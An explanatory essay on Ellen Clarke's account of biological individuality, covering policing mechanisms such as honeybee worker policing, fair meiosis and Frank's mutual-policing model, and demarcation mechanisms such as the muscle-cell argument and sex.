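# Policing and Demarcation: Two Kinds of Mechanism That Make a Biological Individual

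## Why biologists disagree about what counts as one organism

A biological individual, or organism, is a living unit that counts as one for the purposes of natural selection. Population biologists count these units when they measure fitness, roughly an organism's success in surviving and reproducing, and they use the counts to predict which traits will spread. Dogs and horses are easy to count, but many plants, fungi, corals and insects are not. Philosophers of biology call this difficulty the problem of biological individuality.

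Aphids, small insects that feed on plant sap, show why counting organisms is difficult. Female aphids reproduce without mating all summer, then reproduce sexually once at the end of the season. By then, a single fertilised egg may have given rise to thousands of insects that are genetically identical except for new mutations. The philosopher of biology Ellen Clarke (2013) describes two ways of counting them in *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals*. On the sexual view, an organism is everything that grows by ordinary cell division from a fertilised egg, so the summer's whole clone is one individual made up of thousands of insects. On the bottleneck view, an organism is everything that grows from a stage at which the life cycle narrows to one cell or a few. Each aphid develops from a single unfertilised cell, so each aphid is an individual.

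Biologists can reasonably count a clone as one organism or as many. The ecologist Daniel Janzen argued in 1977 that biologists explain the traits of aphids better if they treat the summer generation as one large, subdivided organism, for which producing a second aphid is much like doubling in size. He made the same argument about dandelions, which set seed without fertilisation. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith distinguishes the large, scattered genetic individual that Janzen described from the physiologically independent units that compose it. Both exist, but it is hard to know which to count. Gorelick (2012) raises the same question about grapevine cuttings, the pieces of a chopped-up starfish and the thousands of trunks in a quaking aspen clone.

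The choice matters because counting the wrong units can lead to wrong predictions. In Clarke's hypothetical example, every insect in a clone starts the summer with the same version (allele) of a gene, A1. A mutation then produces another allele, A2, which makes its carriers fitter and is passed to their daughters. By the end of the summer, 80% of the insects carry A2 and 20% carry A1. A biologist who holds the sexual view counts the whole clone as one individual and has recorded it as A1. She assumes that a clone passes on A1 as faithfully as a single insect does, so she expects most of next summer's clones to carry A1. But 80% of the insects that could be parents of those clones carry A2. She has missed a summer of natural selection because it all happened within what she counts as one individual.

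The mistake can get worse when the clones also compete with one another. Suppose half the clones in a field start the summer as pure A1 and half as pure A2, and the A1 clones contribute three gene copies to next year's clones for every two from the A2 clones. A biologist who counts only clones would predict that A1 will rise from 50% to 60%. But if A2 has arisen and spread within each A1 clone as in Clarke's example, only a fifth of that 60% is still A1, so A1's true share next year is 12%.

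Clarke makes the general point with Price's equation, which splits evolutionary change into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect transmission from parent to offspring. When selection within clones opposes selection between them, a biologist who counts clones will overestimate the change. In the invented case, this opposition is strong enough that she also gets the direction of change wrong.

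This argument matters only if members of an aphid clone differ genetically. In *Rapid changes in clonal lines*, Loxdale (2003) argued that what biologists call a clonal genotype may largely reflect how many genetic markers they test, and that if they examined enough of the genome, they might find that each member of a clone differs from the rest. Such variation would make selection possible, but it would not prove that A2-like mutants sweep through real clones. Clarke, however, cites later work by Loxdale and rejects the assumption that there is no variation or selection within aphid clones.

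Clarke argues that biologists can't avoid the problem by counting genes instead of organisms, because nobody can directly count the copies of an allele in a lump of living matter. Biologists sample organisms and assume some degree of uniformity within each one, so they still need to know what counts as one organism. Taking random samples of living tissue at two dates does not help much either, as she had pointed out in *The Problem of Biological Individuality* (2010), because somebody has to decide how far apart the dates should be. Samples taken a few decades apart might show no change in a tree that lives for hundreds of years, but they would miss many rises and falls in a short-lived insect.

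### Selection at more than one level

What the clone-counter overlooked was a population inside her individual. The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin stated in 1970 what a population needs if natural selection is to change it. In *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals* Clarke puts his requirement in a sentence, which comes apart into three conditions:

1. The members of the population vary in some trait.
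2. The variation affects their fitness.
3. The variation is heritable, so that offspring tend to resemble their parents in it.

The usual shorthand for the three conditions is *heritable variance in fitness*, meaning differences in survival or reproduction that pass to descendants. If any condition is missing, selection causes no evolution. Sterile worker insects, for instance, may differ genetically, but they have no offspring to inherit the differences.

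The variation need not be genetic, and Clarke again uses aphids as the example. There is evidence that aphids carry different strains of a bacterium, *Buchnera*, that the strains affect an aphid's chances of reproducing, and that mothers reliably pass them on. Two aphids with identical genes could therefore still differ in a way that selection can act on.

Lewontin's conditions do not mention organisms, so in principle they can hold for any population of things, such as cells in a body, insects in a clone, or clones in a field. They can also hold at several of these levels at once, as they did in the invented aphid case. A *collective* is a collection of living parts, called its *members*, that may itself be an individual. *Selection within collectives* is competition among the members of one collective, and *selection between collectives* is competition among whole collectives. A trait's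 overall success is the sum of how well it tends to do within collectives and how well the collectives that contain it tend to do. These two components can have opposite signs. An altruistic trait, which harms its bearer and helps the group, becomes less common within every mixed group, but it can still spread overall if groups with many altruists do well enough.

In the 1960s most biologists agreed that selection acts on organisms and not on groups of organisms. Clarke (2016), in *A levels-of-selection approach to evolutionary individuality*, describes the insight that complicated this view: an organism such as a human being is itself a group of cells that somehow became an individual. Anyone who accepts that selection acts on humans must also accept that it acts on some groups. The open question is what a group must be like for selection to act on it in the same way.

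In an *evolutionary transition in individuality*, units that once reproduced independently become parts of a new, larger individual. Separate genes combined into chromosomes, simple cells into the complex cells of plants and animals, and complex cells into many-celled bodies. Some many-celled animals later formed colonies.

The origin of animals is the most familiar case. Clarke's account starts roughly 800 million years ago with choanoflagellates, single-celled organisms that look much like one of the cell types in a sponge. They divide in two, stick together only in simple ways and have at most five kinds of cell. She counts horses among the lineage's living descendants, with their hearts, brains, eyes and elaborate immune systems. An unbroken chain of intermediate forms connects choanoflagellates to horses. Somewhere along that chain, the individual stopped being the cell and became the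 whole animal, but it is far from obvious where this happened or which of the many changes was responsible.

Biologists disagree about how many times multicellular life has evolved because they define it differently. Clarke reports that some call a lineage multicellular only if it has at least eight types of cell, while others accept any cluster of cells that stick to each other. Estimates therefore range from 7 to 25. Differing definitions also cause the aphid problem, on a much smaller scale.

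### At least fifteen definitions

In 2010 Clarke collected thirteen properties that biologists and philosophers had proposed as defining an organism. She left out two popular ones, functional integration and autonomy, because in their general form they are too vague to determine what counts as an organism. Almost everything is organised in some sense; a motor-racing pit crew is highly coordinated, but nobody thinks it is an organism. By 2013 she included both and wrote of at least fifteen candidates. Some concern origins and descent, such as having a distinctive genotype, a repeating life cycle or parts that disperse together. Others concern design, such as bearing adaptations or having parts that cooperate.

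She concentrates on six:

- *sex*, or origin in a fertilised egg;
- *bottlenecks*, stages at which the life cycle narrows to one or a few cells;
- *germ-soma separation*, a division of labour in which some cells reproduce the organism and the rest only maintain it;
- *policing mechanisms*, which keep the parts from competing;
- *spatial boundaries*, such as a skin or a cell wall;
- *immune response*, by which a body accepts its own parts and rejects foreign ones.

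The choice among these properties matters because they do not always occur together. In her 2010 paper, Clarke tested five of the six, all except policing, on awkward cases. The table gives her verdicts.

| Is it an organism, going by… | Lobster's claw | Aspen grove | Puppy | Honeybee colony | Portuguese man o' war | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | no | unclear | yes | no | unclear | no |
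| Bottleneck | no | unclear | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Germ-soma separation | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Spatial boundaries | yes | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Immune response | no | unclear | yes | unclear | yes | yes |

Clarke acknowledges that some of these verdicts are rough. The bee colony gets a "yes" for having a bottleneck only if a small founding group can count in place of a single cell. The aspen grove is mostly unclear because its trees may still share one root system or may have lost their connections long ago, and finding out would take a lot of digging. The man o' war looks like a jellyfish and does well in the table, yet biologists usually class it as a colony. One could dispute any single entry, but only the puppy gets a "yes" in every row, and no two rows are the same. This is enough to show, as Clarke intended, that the definitions pick out different classes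 of things.

Biologists also disagree about real cases, not only thought experiments. In 1992 a team of biologists announced, from genetic evidence, that a fungus in Michigan was among the largest and oldest organisms on Earth, covering 15 hectares and about 1,500 years old. As Clarke recounts, the fungus specialist Clive Brasier objected that the clone had broken up functionally and had no definite boundary, and that it was better to think of it as the centre of an infection by a population of fungi. Both sides could accept the same genetic data and still disagree about how many organisms there were.

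Requiring every property at once would not solve the problem, because it would exclude bacteria, which lack germ-soma separation, and summer aphids, which reproduce asexually. Clarke concluded that biologists need some standard from outside the list of properties to decide which one should take priority in each case.

### Different means to the same ends

*The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals* (2013) supplies that standard by going back to natural selection. Clarke asks why each property seemed important to the people who chose it, and finds that their reasons overlap far more than their definitions do. Each had noticed a structure or process that helps determine the level at which selection acts, either by suppressing selection among the parts (policing) or by enabling selection between the wholes (demarcation). The definitions conflict only if each treats one such structure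 or process as essential. If they describe different ways of policing or demarcating, they can all be partly correct.

Philosophers call a function *multiply realizable* when quite different structures can perform it. Clarke compares organisms to eyes, which insects, molluscs and owls all have, although the structures differ greatly between these groups. A definition of eyes based on the owl's anatomy would imply that flies have none. Similarly, Clarke argues, a creature may lack every mechanism that suppresses selection among the parts of a vertebrate and still be an organism, provided that it has other mechanisms that suppress selection among its own parts. Her account therefore does more than reconcile the older definitions, since it denies that any of the particular structures they name is necessary.

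Clarke concedes that an argument from unity is only as strong as the appeal of unity and the credibility of the views it unites. Her second argument does not depend on the older authors. Biologists wanted a definition of the organism so that measurements of fitness would support sound predictions. To make such predictions, they must find the levels at which things show heritable variance in fitness, because selection can produce change only at those levels. The definition should therefore include the mechanisms that determine which levels those are, whatever earlier writers may have thought. This seems the better of the two arguments, though it will persuade only readers who agree that the purpose of the concept is to predict evolutionary change.

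Under this proposal, biologists studying aphids no longer have to choose between the sexual view and the bottleneck view. They ask how much selection the mechanisms at work allow within a clone and how much between clones. If there is scope for both, they should count individuals at both levels. Clarke's rule is that a model should track traits at every level where the capacity for heritable variance in fitness is more than negligible, and she leaves what counts as negligible to practical judgement. In higher vertebrates, the body suppresses competition among its cells so effectively that biologists can usually leave the cells out of their models.

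Clarke developed the account over fifteen years. Her 2010 paper posed the problem without offering a solution, and her 2013 paper gave the functional definition. In 2016 she added a way to measure how far selection has shifted from members to collectives, and argued that the capacity to undergo selection makes something an individual, even if no selection is currently happening. In her book *The units of life*, Clarke (2025) presents the division of the living world into separate chunks as an idealisation justified by its usefulness.

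In *Ellen Clarke, The Units of Life*, Dupré (2026) largely admires Clarke's book but disagrees with her about a good deal. He reports that she keeps both kinds of mechanism and now speaks of "evolutionary potential", the capacity to found a new evolving lineage. This capacity comes in degrees. One example is Pando, a grove of quaking aspen in Utah that covers about 43 hectares and may have grown from a single plant 80,000 years ago. On Clarke's view, the young grove was clearly one individual, but parts of it gradually began to qualify as individuals themselves as roots decayed and mutations built up. She does not think biology can identify the moment when one individual became many, which she says depends on "how much error to tolerate in the fine-grained detail" (quoted in Dupré 2026).

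## Policing: suppressing selection among the parts

A human body accumulates mutations, as an aspen grove does, but it stays one individual for life. Clarke attributes much of the difference to how far the human body suppresses natural selection among its own cells. She defines a *policing mechanism* as "any mechanism that inhibits the capacity of an object to undergo within-object selection". In 2016 she added that such a mechanism works by reducing the heritable variance in fitness among the object's parts.

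The definition specifies an effect but not what produces it, because of an older dispute. Richard Dawkins had defended bottlenecks by arguing that a body grown from one cell is genetically uniform, which leaves selection no variation to act on. But the uniformity is never complete. Godfrey-Smith points out that, because of mutation, almost no two cells in a human body are exactly alike. Some biologists therefore preferred to define the organism by germ-soma separation, and John Maynard Smith and Leo Buss argued over which of the two mattered more when a group of cells first became an individual. Plants can be individuals without either, and Clarke thinks the argument loses its point once both sides see that bottlenecks and germ lines do the same job.

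Clarke does not present this step as original. Richard Michod, David Queller and Joan Strassmann, among others, had already defined organisms by low internal conflict, regardless of what keeps that conflict low. She differs from them by arguing that an individual needs demarcation as well as policing.

### Which condition each mechanism removes

A policing mechanism can act on any of Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, its effect on fitness, or its inheritance. Removing any one of them stops selection among the members, and weakening any one reduces that selection.

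| Mechanism | Members that would otherwise compete | Condition removed or weakened |
|---|---|---|
| One-parent inheritance of mitochondria | Mitochondria from two parents | Variation |
| Programmed cell death | Cells of one body | Variation |
| Fair meiosis | Paired chromosomes | Effect on fitness |
| Silencing of mobile genes | Genes that copy themselves within a genome | Effect on fitness |
| Worker policing | Workers in an insect colony | Effect on fitness |
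| Germ-soma separation | Cells of one body | Inheritance or effect on fitness, depending on the explanation |

Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy, descend from free-living bacteria and still carry their own DNA. If both parents passed on their mitochondria, an embryo would contain two lineages, and the faster-multiplying one could take over even if it served the cell badly. When only one parent passes them on, usually the mother in animals, the embryo's mitochondria start out nearly alike. Later in life, cells with dangerous mutations destroy themselves through programmed cell death before they can found lineages that compete with their neighbours.

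Fair meiosis leaves the differences between paired chromosomes in place but stops them from affecting which one gets into an egg or sperm. Meiosis is the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Each egg or sperm receives one chromosome from each pair, and in a fair division both have the same chance of getting in. The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2003), in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, traces the idea that this fairness matters to work by Egbert Leigh in 1971. When the division is fair, a chromosome can leave more copies only if the organism has more offspring, which benefits its partner equally. In the exceptions, called *meiotic drive*, one chromosome gets into more than half of the eggs or sperm and spreads in place of its partner.

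Cells control mobile genes, called transposons, in a similar way. Transposons copy themselves into new places in the genome, so a variant that copies itself more often can multiply without benefiting the organism. Short RNA molecules called siRNAs silence a transposon after the cell has transcribed it into RNA. The organism's offspring can still inherit the fast-copying variant, but it no longer has an advantage over slower ones. Clarke uses this case to illustrate a mechanism that removes the fitness effects of genetic variants.

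These cases show why Clarke rejects genetic uniformity as the test of an individual. A collective can contain plenty of genetic variation and still undergo little selection among its parts. Uniformity is not enough either, as the aphids' inherited bacteria show.

### Two explanations of germ-soma separation

Biologists often use germ-soma separation to distinguish *Volvox carteri*, a multicellular alga with a specialised germ line, from its single-celled relative *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*. They agree that this division of labour matters, but Clarke observes that it is surprisingly hard to say what it does.

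Buss's explanation concerns inheritance. A mutation that makes a liver cell divide faster than its neighbours dies with the body, because liver cells do not produce eggs or sperm. Cells can still compete during a single lifetime, and cancer is one result. Clarke does not treat most cancers as evidence of failed policing, because each cancerous lineage is an evolutionary dead end. She makes an exception for germ-line cancers and for contagious cancers, such as the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils, whose cells outlive the animal in which they arose.

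According to Godfrey-Smith, whether a cell joins the germ line depends largely on its position in the developing embryo. Cells differ enormously in how many descendants they leave, but these differences do not arise because some cells have better traits than others, so selection has no trait to favour. Michod gives a third explanation, which is that body cells do not really have fitness, so variation among them cannot produce fitness differences.

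Clarke does not need to choose between these explanations, because under both there is less selection within the organism, but they differ on how germ-soma separation might fail. If Buss is right, the danger comes from mutations that arise before the germ line separates, so earlier separation gives better protection. If Godfrey-Smith is right, the danger comes from any mutation that helps a cell enter the germ line, because such a mutation restores the link between a cell's traits and its success.

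### Why honeybee workers eat one another's eggs

Biologists have studied policing most closely in honeybees. Workers cannot mate, but they have ovaries, and in bees, ants and wasps an unfertilised egg develops into a male. A worker could therefore have sons, yet very few do. *Male Production*, a set of lecture slides by Ratnieks, describes how Kirk Visscher measured this in 1989. Visscher set up colonies in which the queen carried two copies of a recessive gene for pale colour and had mated only with normally coloured males. All her sons were pale, but half of any workers' sons would have the normal colour. After screening thousands of males, he estimated that about one male in a thousand was a worker's son.

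This looks odd at first, because a worker is more closely related to her own sons than to the queen's. Relatedness here means the chance that a gene copy drawn at random from the worker is also present, by descent, in the relative. Females have two sets of genes, one from each parent. Males have a single set, which comes from their mother. A worker's relatedness to the males her colony might rear is therefore:

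- *Her own son:* 1/2, because she passes on half her genes.
- *Her brother, the queen's son:* 1/4. Half of her genes came from the queen, and each of those has a half chance of being in the brother.
- *A full sister's son:* 3/8. Half of her genes came from her father, who has only one set to give, so her full sister certainly carries them and passes each to a son with a chance of one half. This contributes 1/4. Her genes from the queen contribute another 1/8.
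- *A half-sister's son:* 1/8, because only the genes from the queen count.

Suppose the queen has mated with k unrelated males, who father equal shares of the workers. In a large colony, another worker chosen at random is a full sister with probability 1/k and otherwise a half-sister. A worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is then

(1/k)(3/8) + (1 − 1/k)(1/8) = 1/8 + 1/(4k).

With one mate, the average is 3/8, which is more than the 1/4 for a brother. With two mates the two are equal. With more than two, a worker is more closely related to the queen's sons than to the sons of other workers. Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, which puts the average between 0.15 and about 0.14. (Ratnieks and Frank also use a scale on which all these values are doubled, which does not move the threshold.)

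A honeybee worker therefore gains most by raising her own sons, next most from the queen's sons and least from the sons of other workers. Selection favours both laying eggs and destroying the eggs of other workers. Because this is true of every worker, any worker that tries to reproduce faces thousands of nestmates that gain by stopping her. A queen could not police a colony of up to 50,000 workers alone, but in small colonies, such as those of bumblebees, queens do eat workers' eggs or attack the workers that lay them.

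The threshold of two mates assumes that each worker's son replaces exactly one of the queen's. Frank's version of the argument includes the rate of replacement. It implies that if a worker's son displaced only three-quarters of a queen's son on average, the queen would need more than four mates before selection favoured policing. In this model, workers police because doing so shifts reproduction towards closer relatives, and Frank stresses that the colony does not become more efficient. The case therefore suits a definition by effect, because egg-eating suppresses selection among workers even if it did not evolve for the good of the colony.

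#### The egg-transfer experiment

Ratnieks and Visscher (1989), in *Worker policing in the honeybee*, tested whether workers can tell queen-laid eggs from worker-laid ones. They took queen-laid eggs from colonies with a queen and worker-laid eggs from colonies without one, and placed them in neighbouring drone cells, the larger cells in which bees rear males. They then put the comb into a third colony, behind a grid that kept the queen out. Within an hour, many of the worker-laid eggs had gone while queen-laid eggs remained. All 15 colonies discriminated against the worker-laid eggs.

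This is good evidence that workers can discriminate, but weaker evidence of what normally happens in a hive. Handling may have made eggs of both kinds more likely to disappear, and the worker-laid eggs also came from a different sort of colony. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, avoided the second problem by using genetic markers to identify workers' eggs in colonies that had a queen. He estimated that workers laid about 7% of the male eggs, and that only about one worker in ten thousand was laying. If 7% of male eggs but only 0.1% of adult males come from workers, a worker's egg has roughly one seventy-fifth of a queen's egg's chance of becoming an adult. Some of that gap could exist because workers' eggs are weaker, but Visscher found that nestmates removed them rapidly. He described the colony as a stalemate, in which continuing conflict between laying and policing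 keeps reproduction cooperative.

#### Comparing species

If relatedness explains worker policing, workers should police more often in species whose queens mate with many males. Tom Wenseleers and Ratnieks tested this in 2006 on data from 109 species of ants, bees and wasps, and Ratnieks gives the results in his slides:

| | Workers more related to queen's sons | Workers not more related to queen's sons |
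|---|---|---|
| Species with worker policing | 7 of 7 | 7 of 34 |
| Species with queen policing | 0 of 4 | 30 of 34 |
| Average share of males that are workers' sons | 0.14% (15 species) | 14% (75 species) |

The figure of 14% covers only species in which workers are more closely related to one another's sons than to the queen's. The correlations remained significant after the researchers allowed for the tendency of related species to resemble each other. The second row supports both Clarke's approach and the relatedness theory. Where workers seldom police, queens usually do, with much the same effect. Still, seven species is a small group, and the researchers acknowledged that much of the variation was unexplained.

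The low figure of 14% is itself a difficulty. In species whose workers are more closely related to each other's sons than to their brothers, the theory suggests that workers should produce most of the males. But Robert Hammond and Laurent Keller analyzed 50 species and found that workers produced less than 10% of the males in 30 of the 43 species where kinship predicted a majority, as Susan Milius reported in *Science News*. Queen policing may account for part of this, and so may the work a colony loses when its workers lay eggs. *The effect of sex-allocation biasing on the evolution of worker policing* (Foster and Ratnieks, 2001) considered another possible cause, conflict over how many males and females a colony raises, because workers also police in some species whose queens mate only once. Relatedness explains policing in honeybees but not in every species, and the precise conditions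 for it were still unclear when *Evolution of worker policing* (2016) appeared.

#### Deterrence

Policing can also discourage workers from laying eggs. A worker whose eggs will almost certainly be eaten does better to spend her effort on the colony. Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared nine wasp species with the honeybee and found that fewer workers lay eggs in species where policing destroys a larger share of the workers' eggs.

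Honeybee workers can still reproduce. According to Châline, Martin and Ratnieks, in *Worker policing persists in a hopelessly queenless honey bee colony (Apis mellifera)*, workers normally stop policing when their colony loses its queen and fails to raise another. Many of them then lay eggs, and the colony rears a last batch of males before it dies out. The researchers found one colony that kept policing after it had become hopelessly queenless, even though 12.6% of its workers had active ovaries. Such a colony leaves no last generation of males. Most honeybee colonies therefore stop suppressing selection among workers when doing so no longer serves the workers' genetic interests.

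### Frank's model of mutual policing

The bee argument leaves out any fitness a bee loses by eating eggs. If policing substantially lowers the policer's own fitness, it is harder to explain why any member of a group would do it, since the whole group shares the benefit. Frank (1995) addressed this problem in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, with a model he restated in 2003. In the model, the members of a group draw on a common resource, and each can try to take more than its share.

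Let z be one member's selfishness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Z the average selfishness in its group. Without policing, the member's fitness is

w = (z/Z)(1 − Z).

The factor z/Z is the member's share relative to the others, and 1 − Z is the group's productivity. A greedier member gets a larger share of the group's output but reduces that output.

The stable level of selfishness depends on r, the relatedness of a member to its group, counting the member itself. In a population where everyone is equally selfish (z = Z), a small increase in one member's selfishness raises its fitness at a rate of (1 − Z)/Z. But relatives tend to share the trait, so the group's average rises by r times as much, and each unit of that rise lowers the member's fitness by 1/Z. The gain and the loss balance when 1 − Z = r, so selfishness settles at 1 − r and fitness at r. Self-restraint alone therefore protects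 only groups of close relatives. In a group of clones, r is 1 and nobody is selfish. Where r is 1/4, selfishness settles at 3/4 and the group wastes three-quarters of what it could have produced.

Now let members spend effort a on policing, at a cost of c per unit, and let A be the group's average policing effort. In the simplest case, where selfishness has no separate cost of its own, Frank gives fitness as

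w = (1 − ca)[A + (1 − A)(z/Z)][1 − (1 − A)Z].

The first factor is what the member has left after contributing to policing. In the second, members share a proportion A of the resources fairly and compete only for the rest. The third is the group's productivity, which falls less because policing prevents part of the damage from selfishness.

When policing is initially absent, it spreads if r < 1 − c, so low relatedness favours it. Suppose c is 0.5, nobody polices, and a mutant appears that polices at level 0.1. If r is 1/4, the average policing level in the mutant's group is 0.025, and the mutant's fitness rises from 0.250 to about 0.255. If r is 3/4, the group average is higher, at 0.075, but the mutant's fitness falls from 0.750 to about 0.730, because close relatives already restrain themselves and policing can prevent little further loss.

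Policing in this model reduces the effect of members' selfishness, not the selfishness itself. In a group with r at 1/2, the formula implies that dividing half the resources fairly through policing raises stable selfishness from 0.50 to 0.67, because members bear less of the damage that their selfishness does to the group. The part of that selfishness that escapes policing still falls from 0.50 to 0.33. Clarke's definition counts this as policing because it concerns how much scope for selection remains among the members, not how they are disposed to behave. In the wasps and honeybees that Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared, by contrast, better policing went with fewer attempts by workers to lay eggs. Laying has drawbacks for a worker that selfishness in this simple version of the model lacks.

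Frank (1996) also allowed for members of unequal strength. He argued that small differences in resources can produce large differences in how much each member polices, because policing burdens strong members less. A few members may therefore do most of the "mutual" policing.

The model's optimistic conclusion depends on particular assumptions. El Mouden, West and Gardner, in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, pointed out that the factor 1 − ca means a policer loses a fraction of what it would otherwise have had. In a very selfish group this is little, so policers lose least where the group most needs policing. When they removed that assumption, selection favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness. They also found that full policing does not evolve if policing cannot restore everything that selfishness destroys. Frank's model therefore explains well why low relatedness need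 not doom a group, but it is less reliable as a prediction that policing will become complete.

### Policing, punishment and surveillance

Clarke uses "policing" more broadly than most biologists who study insects. *A Test of Worker Policing Theory in an Advanced Eusocial Wasp* uses the term for preventing individual workers from reproducing, in conflicts over who produces a colony's males. It lists two methods that have been observed, attacking the workers that reproduce and destroying their eggs. In Frank's model, too, policing means that some members actively repress the competitive behaviour of others. Fair meiosis is policing in Clarke's sense, but it fits neither of these other descriptions because no chromosome represses another.

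Punishment is a narrower term still. In *Cooperation and punishment, especially in humans*, Gardner and West list policing and the threat of punishment as separate solutions to the problem of costly cooperation. Frank notes that biologists sometimes use the word "punishment" when repressing a selfish neighbour brings no immediate benefit to the punisher or the group. Such punishment can evolve only if the punisher or its relatives gain later, perhaps because the offender behaves better or because cooperative members have driven it out.

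On Clarke's definition, punishment counts as policing only if it reduces the capacity for further selection within the group by leaving less heritable variation in fitness. If a group kills its cheats and the cooperators have more offspring as a result, that is itself selection within the group. The same condition applies to programmed cell death, which selects against mutant cells by killing them.

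Surveillance is not part of the definition either. Honeybee workers must somehow tell a queen's egg from a worker's, but one-parent inheritance of mitochondria is a form of policing that involves no detection of cheats. Conversely, a group that watches every member closely but still lets the selfish ones leave more offspring is not policing them.

### Reduction or abolition

Biologists who accept that individuals need policing disagree about how much they need. Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen set the strictest standard, under which a group can have adaptations of its own only if selection within it is "completely abolished". They argue that this can happen either because the members are clones, with no genetic differences for selection to act on, or because policing removes every opportunity for competition.

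Clarke accepts that policing could in principle be complete, but she rejects the argument from clonality. Clones can still inherit non-genetic differences. Clonality also describes only a group's present state, which mutation will soon change in any group large enough to see. It therefore cannot guarantee that selection within the group will remain impossible, whereas a mechanism that keeps suppressing such selection can at least support predictions.

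Requiring policing to abolish selection among the parts completely would exclude most of the familiar examples of individuals. About one honeybee male in a thousand is a worker's son, and meiotic drive occasionally occurs even in well-policed genomes. If we relaxed the standard to "almost abolished", we would have to specify how much selection may remain. Clarke prefers a continuous scale, on which collectives with stronger policing have a higher degree of individuality.

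Her main reason concerns how policing mechanisms originated. Germ-soma separation, fair meiosis and worker policing are complex, which suggests that selection produced them. If selection between collectives cannot begin until selection within them has ended, then it cannot have produced the mechanisms that ended it. Clarke avoids this circularity by allowing partial suppression. A single mutation that makes cells slightly sticky causes some clumping, which slightly reduces competition among cells and permits a little selection between clumps. That selection can then favour better policing. Selection between collectives must therefore be able to begin before suppression is complete, though it may eventually make suppression complete.

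Gardner and Grafen could reply that they are answering a different question. They want to know when a group's traits are designed for the group's benefit, and any remaining competition among members casts some doubt on that. Clarke wants to know which units biologists should count, and a little selection among the parts is no reason to stop counting the whole as a unit.

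## Demarcation: making selection between wholes possible

Suppose that policing did abolish all selection among the parts of some living thing. Clarke argues that this would still not make it an organism, because policing only takes a capacity away. It stops the parts from evolving at one another's expense, but leaves open whether the whole can evolve. Her example is a human muscle cell, and her argument has four steps:

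1. A muscle cell has ample policing mechanisms, which keep its genes and its organelles (working parts such as mitochondria) from competing.
2. If policing were enough to make something an organism, a muscle cell would be an organism.
3. Organisms are the units that population biologists need to count, so biologists would have to count each person's muscle cells to understand human evolution better.
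4. Biologists have no need to count them.

So a muscle cell is not an organism, and policing is not enough.

Step 3 is the most open to dispute. A physiologist who thinks of an organism as something that keeps itself alive has no reason to accept it, though she may reach the same verdict, since a muscle cell depends on the rest of the body for food and oxygen. Step 4 is hard to deny for anyone who shares Clarke's view of what the concept is for. People with stronger muscles may have more children, but a biologist can record strength as a trait of the person. The body has suppressed the muscle cell's own capacity for selection. No muscle cell has descendants in the next human generation, so the success of one over another can't change what later humans are like.

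Requiring the parts to cooperate does not solve the problem. Queller and Strassmann include cooperation in their definition of an organism, but Clarke replies that the parts of a muscle cell cooperate very well.

Mitochondria lost their individuality in a similar way when larger cells absorbed their free-living ancestors. Clarke therefore thinks that an organism must both control conflict among its parts and avoid becoming a mere part of something larger.

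### Cancer cells

The muscle-cell argument doesn't seem to account for cancer, since Lewontin's three conditions all hold among the cells while a tumour grows. Clarke replies, as she does about policing, that most cancers are evolutionary dead ends.

This reply depends on the time scale. A doctor who wants to know whether a tumour will become resistant to a drug has to consider competition between cell lineages, much as a biologist studying aphids has to consider competition between insects within one summer. But the winning aphids become the parents of next year's clones, while the winning tumour cells usually leave no descendants after the patient dies. Step 4 still holds, because it concerns human evolution. Body cells do have some capacity for selection, but it is negligible over human generations, which is enough for Clarke's rule about what to count.

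Clarke makes an exception for contagious cancers, such as the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils. A biologist who counted only the devils would miss a second evolving population, the tumour cells. They count as one because they can leave the body before it dies, even if they police their own parts no better than a muscle cell does.

### Two definitions of demarcation

The muscle cell lacks what Clarke calls demarcation. Her 2013 paper defines the term twice. In the narrower definition, a demarcation mechanism is anything that "increases or maintains" an object's capacity to take part in selection between objects of its kind. The word "maintains" includes mechanisms that only protect an existing capacity. For example, aggression between insect colonies discourages insects from moving between them, which keeps the colonies distinct.

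Demarcation, like policing, is defined by its effect and can be achieved by different means. A mechanism can demarcate by making wholes differ, by making their differences affect survival or reproduction, or by making the differences heritable.

This works well for collectives, whose members could already reproduce before they joined, but less well for the simplest organisms. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes collectives from "simples", which have no smaller organisms as parts. Simples must exist, because organisms can't be made of smaller organisms without end. He takes bacteria as the standard example, while others prefer viruses, genes or simpler molecules that copy themselves. Policing does not apply to a simple, because it has no living parts that could compete. Clarke concedes that her two kinds of mechanism explain what makes something one living thing, but not what makes it alive.

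One solution is to restrict the definition to collectives, as Godfrey-Smith does with his own. Clarke's bolder alternative is to redefine a demarcation mechanism as any mechanism that "positively grounds" an object's capacity to take part in selection between objects. Whatever first enabled a molecule to make imperfect copies of itself then counts as a demarcation mechanism, even though there was no earlier capacity for it to increase or maintain.

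Under the broader wording, demarcation also requires more than freedom from a larger organism's policing. No larger organism suppresses the evolution of a pebble on a beach, but the pebble is not an organism, because it has no offspring that could inherit its shape. Clarke suggests that a simple needs some tendency to multiply, and that the later objects must resemble the earlier one, though imperfectly, so that there is variation. The object wouldn't need to reproduce fully; growing and breaking up at a certain size would be enough. She admits that this account is thin and a full one might have to explain how life began.

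The bolder definition explains how a simple can take part in selection, but Clarke also makes policing mechanisms necessary for being an individual, and a simple has nothing to police. She would still have to exempt simples from this requirement before they could count as individuals.

### Where differences between wholes come from

Sex led Clarke to the idea of demarcation, because she could not see it as a form of policing. Janzen had treated sex as essential to organisms because it puts genes into new combinations. In the nineteenth century, August Weismann had proposed that the purpose of sex is to supply heritable variation. Suppose, for example, that two parents each carry the same two versions of each of ten genes, and that the genes pass to offspring independently. There are three possible combinations for each gene, so the parents can produce 3¹⁰, or 59,049, genetically different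 kinds of offspring, whereas a parent that clones itself produces one kind, apart from new mutations.

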